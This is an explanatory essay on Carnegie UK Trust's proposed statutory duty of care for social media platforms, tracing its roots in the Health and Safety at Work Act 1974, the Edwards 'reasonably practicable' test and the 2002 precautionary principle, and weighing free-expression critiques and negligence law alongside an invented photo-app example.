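# Carnegie UK's Statutory Duty of Care for Online Platforms and Its Roots in Health and Safety Law

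## The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the precautionary principle before 2018

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care that others do not come to harm. In 2018 and 2019 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped to create the communications regulator Ofcom, designed such a duty for social media companies. They did this work for Carnegie UK Trust, a foundation that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie set up in 1913 to improve the well-being of people in Britain and Ireland, and of which Perrin was a trustee. In *Online harm reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) describe the problem as they saw it in early 2018. Reports of harm from social media, including the abuse of women in public life, were multiplying, yet regulators had done little and the existing civil and criminal law was not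 working. Opponents of regulation replied that the technology was too new to legislate for, since most of the evidence showed only a correlation between social media use and harm. Better evidence was hard to get because companies changed their software often, sometimes more than once a day, and outside researchers could not run long trials without a company's help.

Woods and Perrin drew on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (the 1974 Act), which places general safety duties on almost every British employer, for the structure of their scheme. To address the uncertain evidence, they used a 2002 British government text on the precautionary principle, which allows a regulator to act on good reason to suspect harm before the science is settled.

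### The Robens report and the general duties

In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead an inquiry into workplace safety law, and his committee reported in 1972. Britain then had nine main groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. Many of the rules applied to a single industry, and they had accumulated as governments responded to particular accidents. Robens thought the sheer quantity did harm. Löfstedt's review of safety law for the government, *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), quotes his complaint that "there is too much law". The rules also dealt mainly with the physical state of the workplace, and too little with the workforce and the way people organised the work.

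About 1,000 people died at work each year and half a million were injured, but deaths had fallen by around a third over the 1960s and Britain compared well with other countries. Spence (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, concludes from these figures that the proposals were not prompted by a dramatic worsening in safety. However, around a fifth of the workforce was not covered by any safety statute under the old law.

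Robens proposed replacing most of the detailed rules with broad goals for all workplaces. The people who create a risk usually know most about it, so the law should make them responsible for controlling it and let them choose how.

Parliament adopted the plan in the 1974 Act. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3(1) requires the employer, with the same qualification, to avoid exposing anyone else the business may affect to risks to their health or safety. This group includes customers, passers-by and other firms' workers, which makes section 3 the closer precedent for a platform's duty to its users. Neither section prescribes particular precautions, so the general duty covers a mill's new machine from the day it arrives, even if a rule about the guard on one type of loom would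 not.

A duty this general needs supporting rules and guidance before an inspector can enforce it. Employers start with a risk assessment, in which they identify what could hurt people, judge how likely and serious the harm would be, and decide on precautions. The 1974 Act only implied this step, but the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations, now in their 1999 version, make it explicit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, started work on 1 January 1975 and shares enforcement with local authorities. With ministers' consent, it issues approved codes of practice, which give practical ways of meeting the duty. A firm may depart from a code, but if prosecuted, it must show that it complied with the law in another way.

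An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing it. If the work carries a risk of serious injury, the inspector can stop it with a prohibition notice. Breaching the general duties is a crime even if nobody is harmed, though it does not in itself entitle an injured person to sue. Once the prosecution has shown a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The firm in charge may be liable for dangers created mainly by others. The barrister James Williams gives the example of the builder Watkins Jones in Henderson Chambers' *Is there a disparity between the legislation and case law governing health and safety* (2013). The Court of Appeal upheld the company's £450,000 fine after a construction worker's death, although a subcontractor had been mainly at fault.

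In an ordinary workplace, all this happens after the work has begun. The most hazardous industries face permission regimes, under which the operator has to satisfy a regulator before work starts. A nuclear site needs a licence. An offshore oil operator needs HSE to accept its safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that it has the major dangers under control. A large chemical plant must submit a similar safety report under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides the yearly risk of death into acceptable, tolerable and intolerable bands. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to the phrase in the Act.

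### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Parliament did not define that phrase, and *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety trade publication SHP, criticises the omission. HSE takes the meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a damages claim decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949 after a collapse in an underground roadway killed a miner. Under the court's test, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

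The *Edwards* test therefore favours safety. It may require a firm to pay for a measure that costs £2 for every £1 of benefit, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would let the firm refuse. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

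In most decisions, inspectors compare what a firm does with recognised good practice and do no arithmetic. HSE settles what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, trade unions and specialists. Where no good practice exists, as with some new technologies, inspectors go back to first principles and weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it.

HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis includes a worked example of that weighing. The example appears in a July 2004 draft that circulated among pipeline operators as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). A chemical plant has 25 years of life left, and engineers put the chance of a major explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. The example calculates how much the company must spend to eliminate that risk. For each type of casualty, it multiplies the number of people by the value of preventing one such casualty, the yearly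 chance of an explosion (0.00001) and the 25 years remaining.

| Harm | People affected | Value of preventing one case | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would stop at £8,200. HSE then applies a disproportion factor to reflect the tilt of the scales. For an accident this grave it considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000, and it would have to justify any smaller factor. (A later version of the guidance, with updated values, arrives at about £93,000.)

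The sum looks small beside twenty deaths because the explosion is so improbable, with a 1 in 4,000 chance over the plant's remaining life. The sum is also only as reliable as that estimate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the ceiling would rise to £820,000. UKOPA's draft warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and requires firms to test how much the result changes under different assumptions.

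There is also no formula for "gross" disproportion. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors, who start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. It does not let a firm rely on such a calculation alone. The courts may not always require gross disproportion. Williams points to *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", in the Factories Act 1961 demanded no more than the ordinary common-law duty of reasonable care. HSE nonetheless kept the *Edwards* test in guidance updated in 2023.

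### Has the Act worked?

Woods and Perrin wrote that the duties in the 1974 Act "still work well today". Fatality figures seem to support this. In 1974, 651 employees died at work, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive turns 50* (2025). For the year to March 2026, HSE (2026) gives a provisional total of 126 worker deaths, or 0.37 per 100,000, the lowest number on record outside the pandemic years. The improvement is larger than these totals suggest because the 1974 figure excludes the self-employed, who made up about a third of the latest deaths according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Among employees alone, deaths fell from 651 to roughly 84.

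These counts cover accidents and exclude most road deaths. They also exclude deaths from disease, which are far more numerous. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer.

Another explanation for the fall is that Britain stopped doing so much dangerous work. In the late 1960s, mining and quarrying alone killed around 150 workers a year, about as many as died in all industries in the late 2010s. Löfstedt cites HSE research that attributes 24 per cent of the fall in the fatal injury rate over the preceding ten years to the move from manufacturing and heavy industry into services. The effect is greater for non-fatal injuries. Spence, a former chief statistician of HSE, cites a study in which changing occupations accounted for about 60 per cent of the decline between 1986 and 2003.

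The Act could account for much of the rest, but other things were changing too, so Spence looked for a comparison that would show what might have happened without it. Britain's rate of fatal injury fell by an average of 4.8 per cent a year between 1974 and 2019/20, against 3.5 per cent a year in the decade before Robens reported. Over similar periods it fell by 4.4 per cent a year in France, 4.5 in Spain and 4.7 in Poland, none of which, Spence assumes, had a regime like the British one. Britain's rate therefore fell little or no faster than theirs, although in 2018, adjusted for the mix of industries, it was about half the European Union average. The evidence for the Act is stronger on non-fatal injuries. The British rate fell by 4.0 per cent a year from 1986/87, after rising during the 1960s. The French and Spanish rates fell only about half as fast, though Germany did slightly better than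 Britain.

Spence concludes that the regime deserves part of the credit for safer workplaces, especially for the drop in non-fatal injuries. The data support this conclusion but not a stronger one. Spence reaches no conclusion on ill health. The rate at which workers reported stress, depression or anxiety caused by their jobs rose by 131 per cent between 1990 and 2019/20, though greater willingness to report probably explains some of the rise. Even so, the Act's clearest successes concern physical injury, while much of the harm that troubled Woods and Perrin was psychological.

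In March 2011, ministers asked Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, how far they could reduce the Act's burden on business without making work less safe. After more than 250 written responses and over 30 meetings, Löfstedt found no case for radical change. That conclusion carries some weight because the brief was to look for ways to reduce the burden, though Löfstedt acknowledged that there was little independent, peer-reviewed research to draw on. The review mainly criticised how people apply the law. Many small firms could not tell what "reasonably practicable" required of them. Some businesses paid for long documents on every conceivable risk and neglected the serious ones, and small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessment as large firms did. The government accepted all the recommendations, according to its *Common sense restored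 to health and safety*.

### The precautionary principle of 2002

Löfstedt defended the 1974 Act but objected to precaution. He wanted regulators to act on risk, which takes into account how likely a harm is, and complained that some rules rested on the precautionary principle or on hazard alone, meaning the potential to cause harm. Such rules can put people in more danger. After the Hatfield rail crash, speed restrictions on the railways sent more commuters onto the roads, where they were more likely to die. Woods and Perrin borrowed from both the Act and the precautionary principle, so they have to answer this objection.

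The version they chose partly does so. It came from the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a government committee, and followed a series of public controversies in the 1990s. The most serious concerned bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe, but in 1996 they had to announce a probable link to a fatal brain disease in humans. Woods and Perrin also list genetically modified food, cloning, pesticides and radiation from mobile phones among the cases in which decisions could not wait for scientific certainty.

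Carnegie UK Trust's *Submission to Joint Human Rights Committee Inquiry* (2019) reproduces ILGRA's wording. A decision-maker should apply the principle on the best scientific advice available in the time for deciding, and on two conditions:

- The evidence gives sound grounds for suspecting damage to the environment or to the health of people, animals or plants.
- Scientific uncertainty about the consequences or their likelihood is so great that nobody can assess the risk with enough confidence to inform the decision.

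The first condition excludes mere speculation. In *Using the precautionary principle* (2020), the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an official body that scrutinises the evidence behind proposed British regulations, ranks the kinds of evidence that can meet this condition. Direct evidence of the harm is best, followed by evidence from a comparable product or activity. If neither is available, a department may rely on a sound theoretical account of how the harm could occur, with peer review where necessary.

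Under RPC guidance, a weak evidence base does not satisfy the second condition. The department should first make every effort to reduce the uncertainty, and it must show that it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk before the time for effective action has passed. The chemical plant falls outside the principle because its engineers could estimate the chance of an explosion, so the company could do the *Edwards* calculation. The 2002 text is for decisions where there is no usable figure for the risk.

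The two conditions determine when a government may act but not what it should do, so precaution need not mean banning an activity until someone proves it safe, as people often assume. Woods and Perrin stress that ILGRA meant potentially harmful business to go ahead "at risk", with regulation in place, and the committee wrote that the principle should not be an obstacle to innovation. Science for Environment Policy's *The precautionary principle* (2017), a briefing for the European Commission, calls it "an enabling principle" in a caption. ILGRA's method was to construct credible scenarios of harm, which officials could then handle with ordinary risk management tools. This partly answers Löfstedt, since officials would again consider likelihood and cost, even if the first estimates are assumptions.

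Another argument for this course is practical, since a ban gives up the benefits of an activity on evidence no better than the evidence for allowing it, and removes the chance to learn from experience. Woods and Perrin added that companies should welcome the principle because it protects them from politicians who want to prohibit things in a moral panic. If the suspected harm is real, however, people suffer it while the evidence comes in. The approach therefore relies heavily on ILGRA's requirement that governments actively review their decisions and revisit them when new information reduces the uncertainty. A review may come too late for irreversible harm, and the RPC asks departments to consider irreversibility, severity and the number of people affected before they invoke the principle.

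In January 2019 Woods and Perrin described the ILGRA document as "still current" and noted that HSE hosted it. A year later the RPC still treated it as the government's policy guidance on the precautionary principle. The guidance is not binding, and each department decides for itself whether to invoke the principle. If a department does so on poor evidence, the RPC can criticise the reasoning but will not fail the final impact assessment for that reason.

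## The 2018–2019 Carnegie proposal: regulating how platforms are designed and run

Woods and Perrin used the precautionary principle to justify regulating before the evidence was complete, but the principle did not specify what to regulate. Politicians usually began by asking whether a social media company was a publisher, which is responsible for what it prints, or a platform, which only carries other people's words. The European e-Commerce Directive, then in force in Britain, treated such companies as closer to platforms. A company that hosted its users' material was not liable for it until it learned of a problem, and then kept its immunity only if it removed the material quickly.

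Woods and Perrin thought this was the wrong place to start, because either answer has the law regulate individual posts, and there are too many to judge one by one. A hypothetical service that received 10 million posts a day would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts to look at each post for 30 seconds. The variety of what people do online was another obstacle. *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care* (Perrin and Woods, 2018) had already argued that social media was too broad and changed too fast for Parliament to write detailed rules for it.

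### A public place made of code

The Carnegie proposal was to treat a social network as a public place, or a quasi-public one since a company owns it, like an office, a bar or a theme park. A bar owner must by law consider safety when deciding how many people to let in and whether to employ door staff, but is not responsible for every remark a customer makes. As with physical places, standards could differ between services. A general service open to children would need a very low tolerance of harmful behaviour, as a family theme park does, while a site for a team's supporters could allow rougher talk within the law.

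An online platform, like a bar, has a layout that somebody chose. To describe it, Woods and Perrin drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) described software as the architecture of the internet. Code permits some conduct, makes some easier and rules some out, and it shapes behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Woods and Perrin added that code also nudges people, whether or not its designers intend it to. They quoted Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, who said in 2017 that its builders had set out to take up as much of people's time and attention as they could.

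In a December 2019 paper for Carnegie UK Trust, Woods cites a *Wired* report to show how much design choices matter. According to the report, US views of misinformation videos on YouTube fell by half after the company changed its algorithm to favour scientific claims with some evidence behind them.

Woods and Perrin concluded that those who choose how a platform is designed and run should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks. They also made an economic argument based on the "polluter pays" principle. They argued that companies had grown on the assumption that other people would bear the cost of any harm, and that a duty of care would return that cost to the companies.

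The analogy is weakest on how the harm happens. A broken stair injures a customer directly, whereas online abuse harms its victim through another user's words. Critics such as the lawyer Graham Smith have emphasized this difference.

### Why health and safety won

Woods and Perrin compared six existing regimes: telecommunications, broadcasting, age checks for online pornography, data protection, waste disposal, and health and safety. The first two were the obvious candidates, since telecoms companies carry messages and broadcasters supply content. But Woods wrote in October 2018 that their standards came mostly from the top down, and that the regulator could ban a company from the field altogether. That is a drastic power over a service that millions of people use to speak. A prohibition notice under the 1974 Act, by contrast, stops a dangerous activity without stopping the firm from being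 an employer. Broadcasting law also applies to individual programmes, which brings back the problem of scale.

Data protection law and health and safety law both require companies to assess their own risks and choose their own precautions, so the precautions can change with the technology. Waste law offered a precedent for liability for other people's acts. For example, a householder may face prosecution when a builder dumps the household's rubbish. But Woods and Perrin thought the duty of care in waste law was too broad for social media because it does not specify to whom the duty is owed. The 1974 Act had the widest reach, and it protected people in places that companies control.

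That last reason is partly circular, because Woods and Perrin included the regimes for physical spaces when they already saw social networks as similar to public places. The comparison is therefore not independent support for the analogy, but it does support the more modest claim that a general duty can work across very different businesses.

Carnegie UK proposed that Ofcom enforce the new duty, rather than the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), because HSE's strengths lay outside online industries. Using Ofcom would also save the time needed to set up a new body. Ofcom itself had taken three years to go from a government proposal to a working regulator, at a cost of £120 million in 2018 prices.

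### The draft duty

The duty that Woods and Perrin drafted in April 2019 follows the two main sections of the 1974 Act.

| | 1974 Act | Carnegie draft |
|---|---|---|
| People with a contract | Employees: the employer ensures their health, safety and welfare at work (section 2) | Users: the operator ensures that they are "free from harm" arising from the service |
| Other people affected | The employer avoids exposing them to risks to health or safety (section 3) | Non-users: the operator ensures that the service does not leave them "appreciably harmed" |
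| Limit on both duties | So far as is reasonably practicable | So far as is reasonably practicable |

Users take the place of employees because they too have a contract with the company, its terms of service. One non-user Woods and Perrin had in mind was a woman whose intimate images someone posts on a network she has never joined.

The draft differs from the Act in two ways. It uses the term "harm", which is broader than health, safety and welfare. Its duty to non-users also refers to the harm itself, whereas section 3 of the Act covers exposure to risk, so an inspector can act on an unguarded machine before it injures a visitor.

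Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, which Woods and Perrin wrote with their colleague Maeve Walsh in December 2019, keeps both halves of the duty almost word for word. It restores the emphasis on prevention through separate duties to assess risks, minimise them and test the service. The phrase "suitable and sufficient", which describes the risk assessment, comes from the 1999 workplace regulations. The testing duty draws on section 6 of the 1974 Act, which covers those who make or supply articles for use at work. Before anyone extended the Act's model to platforms, ministers had told Parliament that section 6 applied to artificial intelligence and machine learning software.

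The Bill also gives content to "harm" with an open-ended list:

- terrorism and threats to national security
- the stirring up of hatred, including hatred on the basis of sex
- fraud, scams and intellectual property crime
- threats to democracy
- harm to the health, safety and well-being of children and vulnerable people.

Ofcom would fill in the detail through codes of practice. Woods and Perrin answered the complaint that nobody could define harm by saying that Ofcom had protected television and radio audiences from "offensive and harmful material" since 2003. The precedent is helpful but limited, because platforms carry posts written by their users, while broadcasters choose their programmes.

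The 2018 version of the duty covered only services with more than about a million users. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Internet Harm Reduction*, dropped the threshold because small services can also endanger children, and because even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow hygiene rules. A company's size would still affect what it could reasonably be expected to do, so a start-up could concentrate on the obvious high risks. The press, broadcasters and one-to-one messages stayed outside the duty, but messaging services with large or public groups came under it.

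### The harm reduction cycle

Woods and Perrin added a procedure for checking whether a company's precautions work. They modelled it on pollution control and called it the harm reduction cycle:

1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring the scope, quantity and impact of harm, and consults the public and the companies on it.
2. Each company uses the template to measure harm on its own service, and publishes the result as a baseline.
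3. The company publishes an action plan, which separates what it will do at once from what will take longer and forecasts the effect. Users, victims and the regulator comment.
4. The company carries out the plan and measures again. If harm has not fallen, it must plan again, and the regulator may decide that it is in breach. Any new harm goes into the next round.

Companies would count what Woods and Perrin call "artefacts", meaning types of content or features of the system that the regulator's code treats as likely to cause harm. They would not try to measure the effect on each user, and they could use a sample rather than monitor everything.

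An invented example shows how the figures might work. Lantern, a photo-sharing app, carries 5 million replies a month to posts by under-18s. It checks a random sample of 10,000 and finds that 240, or 2.4 per cent, meet the code's definition of abuse. Most came from strangers who saw the post because the app recommended it. Lantern immediately stops recommending children's posts to strangers, and three months later it adds a prompt that asks people to reconsider an aggressive reply. It forecasts that the abusive share will fall to 1.2 per cent.

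| Lantern (invented figures) | Baseline | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per month | 5,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Abusive replies in a sample of 10,000 | 240 | 150 |
| Abusive share | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Estimated abusive replies per month | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Estimated other replies per month | 4,880,000 | 3,940,000 |

The drop is too large to be sampling error, but Lantern has missed its forecast and would have to say what it will do next. If complaints about abuse in its group chats had doubled in the meantime, the next plan would have to deal with those too. The number of abusive replies has halved, but their share of all replies has fallen by only 37.5 per cent, so the template has to specify which figure counts before the company reports.

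A template that measures only harm would omit the last row. Lantern's users now send about 940,000 fewer harmless replies a month, and the cycle as Woods and Perrin describe it does not require anyone to measure that drop.

Only the regulator could enforce the duty, since Woods and Perrin had dropped their early support for an individual right to sue. The regulator could issue notices like those in health and safety law, or impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. In April 2019 Woods and Perrin were wary of switching a service off, because that would silence users who had done nothing wrong. The December Bill nonetheless lets Ofcom order internet providers to block a service if the service has failed in its duty and there is a risk of serious harm, or if it ignores an enforcement notice.

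### Where precaution applies

Woods and Perrin wanted the regulator to apply the precautionary principle when deciding which harms to include in the template, but they held companies only to what was reasonable and foreseeable. A company would not breach the duty by failing to prevent a danger that nobody had reason to suspect. The principle would still affect companies indirectly, because a company could hardly call a suspected harm unforeseeable once the regulator had listed it.

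Woods and Perrin's main example was screen time. In 2018 the four Chief Medical Officers, who advise the governments of the United Kingdom, commissioned University College London to map the research on screens, social media and young people's mental health. *UK CMO commentary on screen time and social media map of reviews* was their response. According to Northern Ireland's Department of Health, the officers found too little evidence for guidelines on screen time but enough to justify a precautionary approach, and they called for a duty of care. Woods and Perrin quote the officers' reasoning that existing research showed no causal effect but did not rule one out, and that precaution had to be balanced against the benefits young people get from screens.

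This is weak support for the 2002 test, which requires sound grounds to suspect harm, not just a failure to rule it out. But much of the Carnegie list does not depend on precaution. Fraud and grooming plainly hurt people, and the police recorded 5,161 offences of sexual communication with a child in 18 months, according to figures from the children's charity NSPCC that Woods and Perrin cite. Precaution is needed mainly for the suspected effects of design on mental health. The cycle does not fully cover these effects, because counting artefacts shows whether exposure has fallen but not whether teenagers feel better. The regulator would need separate research for that, which Woods and Perrin also wanted it to fund.

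The law lecturers Harbinja and Leiser (2022), in *[Redacted]*, use the example of violent video games to show how precaution can go wrong. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, American politicians and journalists blamed such games, and researchers produced more than 300 reports. The American Psychological Association has since found no evidence that the games cause violence. Harbinja and Leiser suggest that if a law like the government's draft Online Safety Bill had existed in the early 2000s, platforms might have removed recordings of people playing them. The 2002 text partly addresses this concern, since it requires officials to revisit a decision when the evidence changes. But a company that had already removed the recordings would have had no duty to restore them.

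### Do rules about systems still suppress speech?

Open Rights Group's *Duty of care*, a critique from a British digital rights organisation, argues that a duty on platforms regulates their users just as much. The group accepts that such a duty could be based on evidence and proportionate to risk, but it sees a problem in setting the threshold for action. A narrow duty would disappoint many of its supporters, while a low threshold would lead to widespread censorship. The group also argues that a duty of care does not by itself ensure that anyone will track the effect on free expression, which Lantern's figures omit.

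Open Rights Group would prefer a law that made the major platforms submit all their content decisions to independent self-regulation. Woods and Perrin thought that self-regulation worked best where industry and public interests coincide, and that they did not coincide here.

Harbinja and Leiser mostly criticise the government's 2021 draft Bill, which had replaced Carnegie's single duty with several specific ones, so some of their objections don't apply to Carnegie's model. For instance, they object to a minister's power to alter Ofcom's codes, but Carnegie's Bill has Ofcom write the codes and only consult ministers. Their main argument does apply. They reject the analogy with health and safety law, which they call the "wet floor paradigm", and argue that rules about systems still require decisions about content. For example, Lantern could not have measured anything until somebody had decided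 which replies were abusive.

Woods replies in the paper for Carnegie UK Trust by dividing online communication into four stages, at which regulation affects speech to different degrees:

- **Creation.** A platform might stop displaying the counts of likes that reward outrageous posts. Woods finds it hard to see this as an intrusion into speech at all.
- **Dissemination.** A platform might change what it recommends. People have a right to speak, but not a right to the largest possible audience.
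- **Engagement.** A platform might remove the button for forwarding a post. Users could still copy and paste it, so any restriction would be slight.
- **Deletion.** Here free expression is directly at stake. Woods treats removal as a last resort, though an appropriate one for material such as images of child sexual abuse.

On this account, most measures at the first three stages are neutral between points of view and leave the post online. The codes in the draft Bill follow the same approach. Six cover matters such as service design and complaints, and only two cover types of content (child sexual exploitation and national security).

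The reply is convincing for like counts and prompts to reconsider, but less so for recommendations. Woods describes a preference for "reliable" sources as neutral between viewpoints, but someone has to decide which sources are reliable, and on a contested subject that decision will favour one side. Keeping a post online also means little if the platform shows it to almost nobody.

Filters that check material before it appears are a harder case. Harbinja and Leiser expect companies to rely on them and regard this as prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. Woods agrees that filtering is more severe than later removal, but argues that a system that only looks for matches with known images of child abuse intrudes far less than one that analyses everything people post.

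### Reasonable practicability and the necessity test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as public safety or the rights of others, and is necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it answers a pressing social need proportionately. The state must prove that all three conditions are met. The *Edwards* test instead puts the burden of proof on the company and gives more weight to safety.

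Favouring safety in this way is easier to defend when the cost is the employer's money. Online, safety measures may also restrict other people's lawful speech, which is not part of the money, time and trouble weighed under *Edwards*. Even if a regulator did count that restriction, the test could still require a measure that damaged speech more than the harm warranted, and such a measure could hardly be necessary under Article 10. Harbinja and Leiser argue that risk should be calculated only after compliance with fundamental rights.

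In a paper for Carnegie UK Trust, Woods starts from the European Convention on Human Rights. Free expression has no automatic priority over the Article 8 right to private life, which includes psychological integrity. A state can also breach Article 8 by doing too little. In *KU v Finland* (2008), someone had posted a dating advertisement in a child's name, and the authorities could not trace whoever had posted it because Finnish law protected anonymous speech. The European Court of Human Rights held that the child was entitled to effective protection by the criminal law. States also have more latitude when two rights conflict. Woods acknowledges, however, that in a case about school bullying the court held that vague and general complaints were not enough to trigger the state's obligation. This suggests that the obligation covers identifiable people more clearly than a whole group at risk.

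The draft Bill makes it possible to apply the two tests in sequence. The Human Rights Act 1998 forbids Ofcom to act incompatibly with the Convention, so Ofcom could not lawfully require a measure that failed the necessity test, however cheap it was. The reasonable practicability test would then determine which of the remaining measures a company had to take.

These safeguards protect users from the regulator better than from the platform. The Human Rights Act 1998 binds public authorities, but Carnegie UK Trust's Bill requires companies only to "have regard" to the Act's limits. The Bill also bars Ofcom from requiring general monitoring but does not stop a company from choosing it. Woods doubts that users have a right to any particular platform, citing *Appleby v UK* (2003), in which protesters lost their claim to hand out leaflets in a private shopping centre, partly because they could go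 elsewhere.

A company has a reason to remove too much if it risks a fine of 4 per cent of turnover for tolerating harm and has no matching duty to leave lawful posts alone. Carnegie's main safeguard is a complaints system that lets either side appeal. The regulator checks how the system works but does not rule on individual posts. Woods concludes that all the measures could be compatible with human rights, depending on the service, the aim and the safeguards. Ofcom would therefore have to justify each measure it requires.

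## Why Woods proposed a statutory duty and not a tort duty of care

The tort of negligence already imposed a duty of care in English law, without needing a regulator or a new Act. It lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness injures them, and judges decide who owes a duty to whom. Woods and Perrin took the idea of a duty of care from negligence law, but they thought it would help few of the people harmed online.

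### A negligence claim by someone who never joined

Woods and Perrin list four things that a claimant must prove:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care to avoid the injury.
2. The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care.
3. That failure caused the damage.
4. The damage was foreseeable and not too remote.

Their example of a non-user whose intimate images appear on a platform shows how hard this list is to satisfy. Suppose Nadia has never had an account with Lantern, the invented photo-sharing app. Her former partner posts intimate pictures of her there, and Lantern's software recommends them to people in her town. She reports the pictures, and Lantern takes nine days to remove them. She sleeps badly and dreads going to work, but a psychiatrist finds no recognised illness.

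Nadia must start by showing that Lantern owed her a duty. Judges extend the law in small steps from existing duties, asking whether the harm was foreseeable, the parties had a close enough relationship, and a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Nadia has no contract with Lantern, and Lantern had no reason to know she existed until she complained. A duty to deal promptly with her complaint is therefore easier to argue for than a duty to design the app so that the pictures never spread. Woods and Perrin thought it "far from certain" that the common law would recognise a duty to someone in her position.

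Nadia's injury is a bigger problem because courts have been reluctant to compensate mental harm in negligence unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. She would probably lose on this point even if she won on all the others. Woods and Perrin considered this threshold inconsistent with the criminal law, which over the previous decade had come to recognise emotional harm in offences such as stalking and coercive control.

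Lantern would add that it did not post the pictures. Courts rarely hold one person liable for what another does. They once made an exception for a borstal, a type of youth prison, when an escaped inmate damaged someone's property, but Lantern does not have custody of its users.

Nadia would also have to separate the harm caused by Lantern's carelessness from the harm her former partner would have caused anyway. If her colleagues saw the pictures within an hour, a faster response to her complaint would not have spared her much. If her former partner also posted them on two other sites, she would need to show how much harm Lantern's copy added.

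Besides suing in negligence, she could sue her former partner for misuse of private information, and data protection law gives individuals claims against companies. Both kinds of claim can compensate distress, but neither addresses the way Lantern designed its recommendations as directly as a duty of care would.

### How a statute could help

Woods and Perrin argued that a statute could "cure or ameliorate the deficiencies of the common law". Parliament could state that platforms owe a duty to non-users and that emotional harm counts. It could also make a company responsible for how its systems handle users' posts. The regulator's codes would indicate what reasonable care involves. In Nadia's case, the regulator could examine Lantern's recommendations and its nine-day delay.

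Woods and Perrin proposed a system in which the regulator would not need to know what caused Nadia's distress, because no statute can make that easier to discover. They wrote that causation in an individual case "falls away" in a general system.

The 1974 Act already works like this. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction over cooling towers that contained the bacteria responsible for legionnaires' disease, although nobody had caught it. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* explains that the court took "risk" to mean the possibility of danger, because a narrower reading would have badly weakened the Act. Inspectors can therefore act before an accident. The law firm Brabners cites a metal recycling company that pleaded guilty to breaching section 2 after a routine inspection, in a case that HSE reported in 2024. Estates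 Gazette notes that the risk must still be real rather than "fanciful or hypothetical". The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in *R v Porter*, which concerned a child and a well-built flight of steps.

Section 47 of the 1974 Act stops claimants from using this low threshold to win damages, because it bars civil claims for breach of the general duties. An injured worker has to sue in negligence instead. Until 2013, workers could often also sue for breach of the more detailed safety regulations. Branson's *End of a century (Pt 1)* describes how the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 ended that right, and with it a century of overlap between civil and criminal liability. For most of its history, the 1974 Act operated alongside a wider set of private claims than it does now, so its record does not clearly show that a regulator alone is enough.

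The Carnegie draft departs from the *Science Museum* rule because its duty to non-users refers to actual harm. A regulator could link that harm to the service across thousands of cases, which is easier than linking it in Nadia's case alone, but it would still need evidence.

In return for this wider duty, companies would not be liable for every failure or for individual items of content, as Woods and Perrin (2021) stress in *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care*. Woods thought the government was losing sight of that distinction when it adopted the phrase "duty of care" in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. In *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, Woods (2019) argues that the White Paper leaned too far towards takedown, enforced through codes for particular types of content. The University of Essex's *Social Media Duty of Care team reply to government White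 Paper* (2019) records that Woods, Perrin and Walsh had already asked ministers to define the duty better. A statutory duty that focuses on takedown leads back to the question a court would ask in Nadia's case, which is whether the company dealt properly with one set of pictures.

### Why individuals could not sue

Parliament could have widened the duty in all these ways and still let Nadia sue for breach. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which makes those who control premises responsible for visitors' safety, has no regulator, and neither does the Defective Premises Act 1972. Injured people enforce both Acts in court. Woods and Perrin thought suing was realistic for a homeowner against a builder, but not for a user against a social media company with far more money and knowledge.

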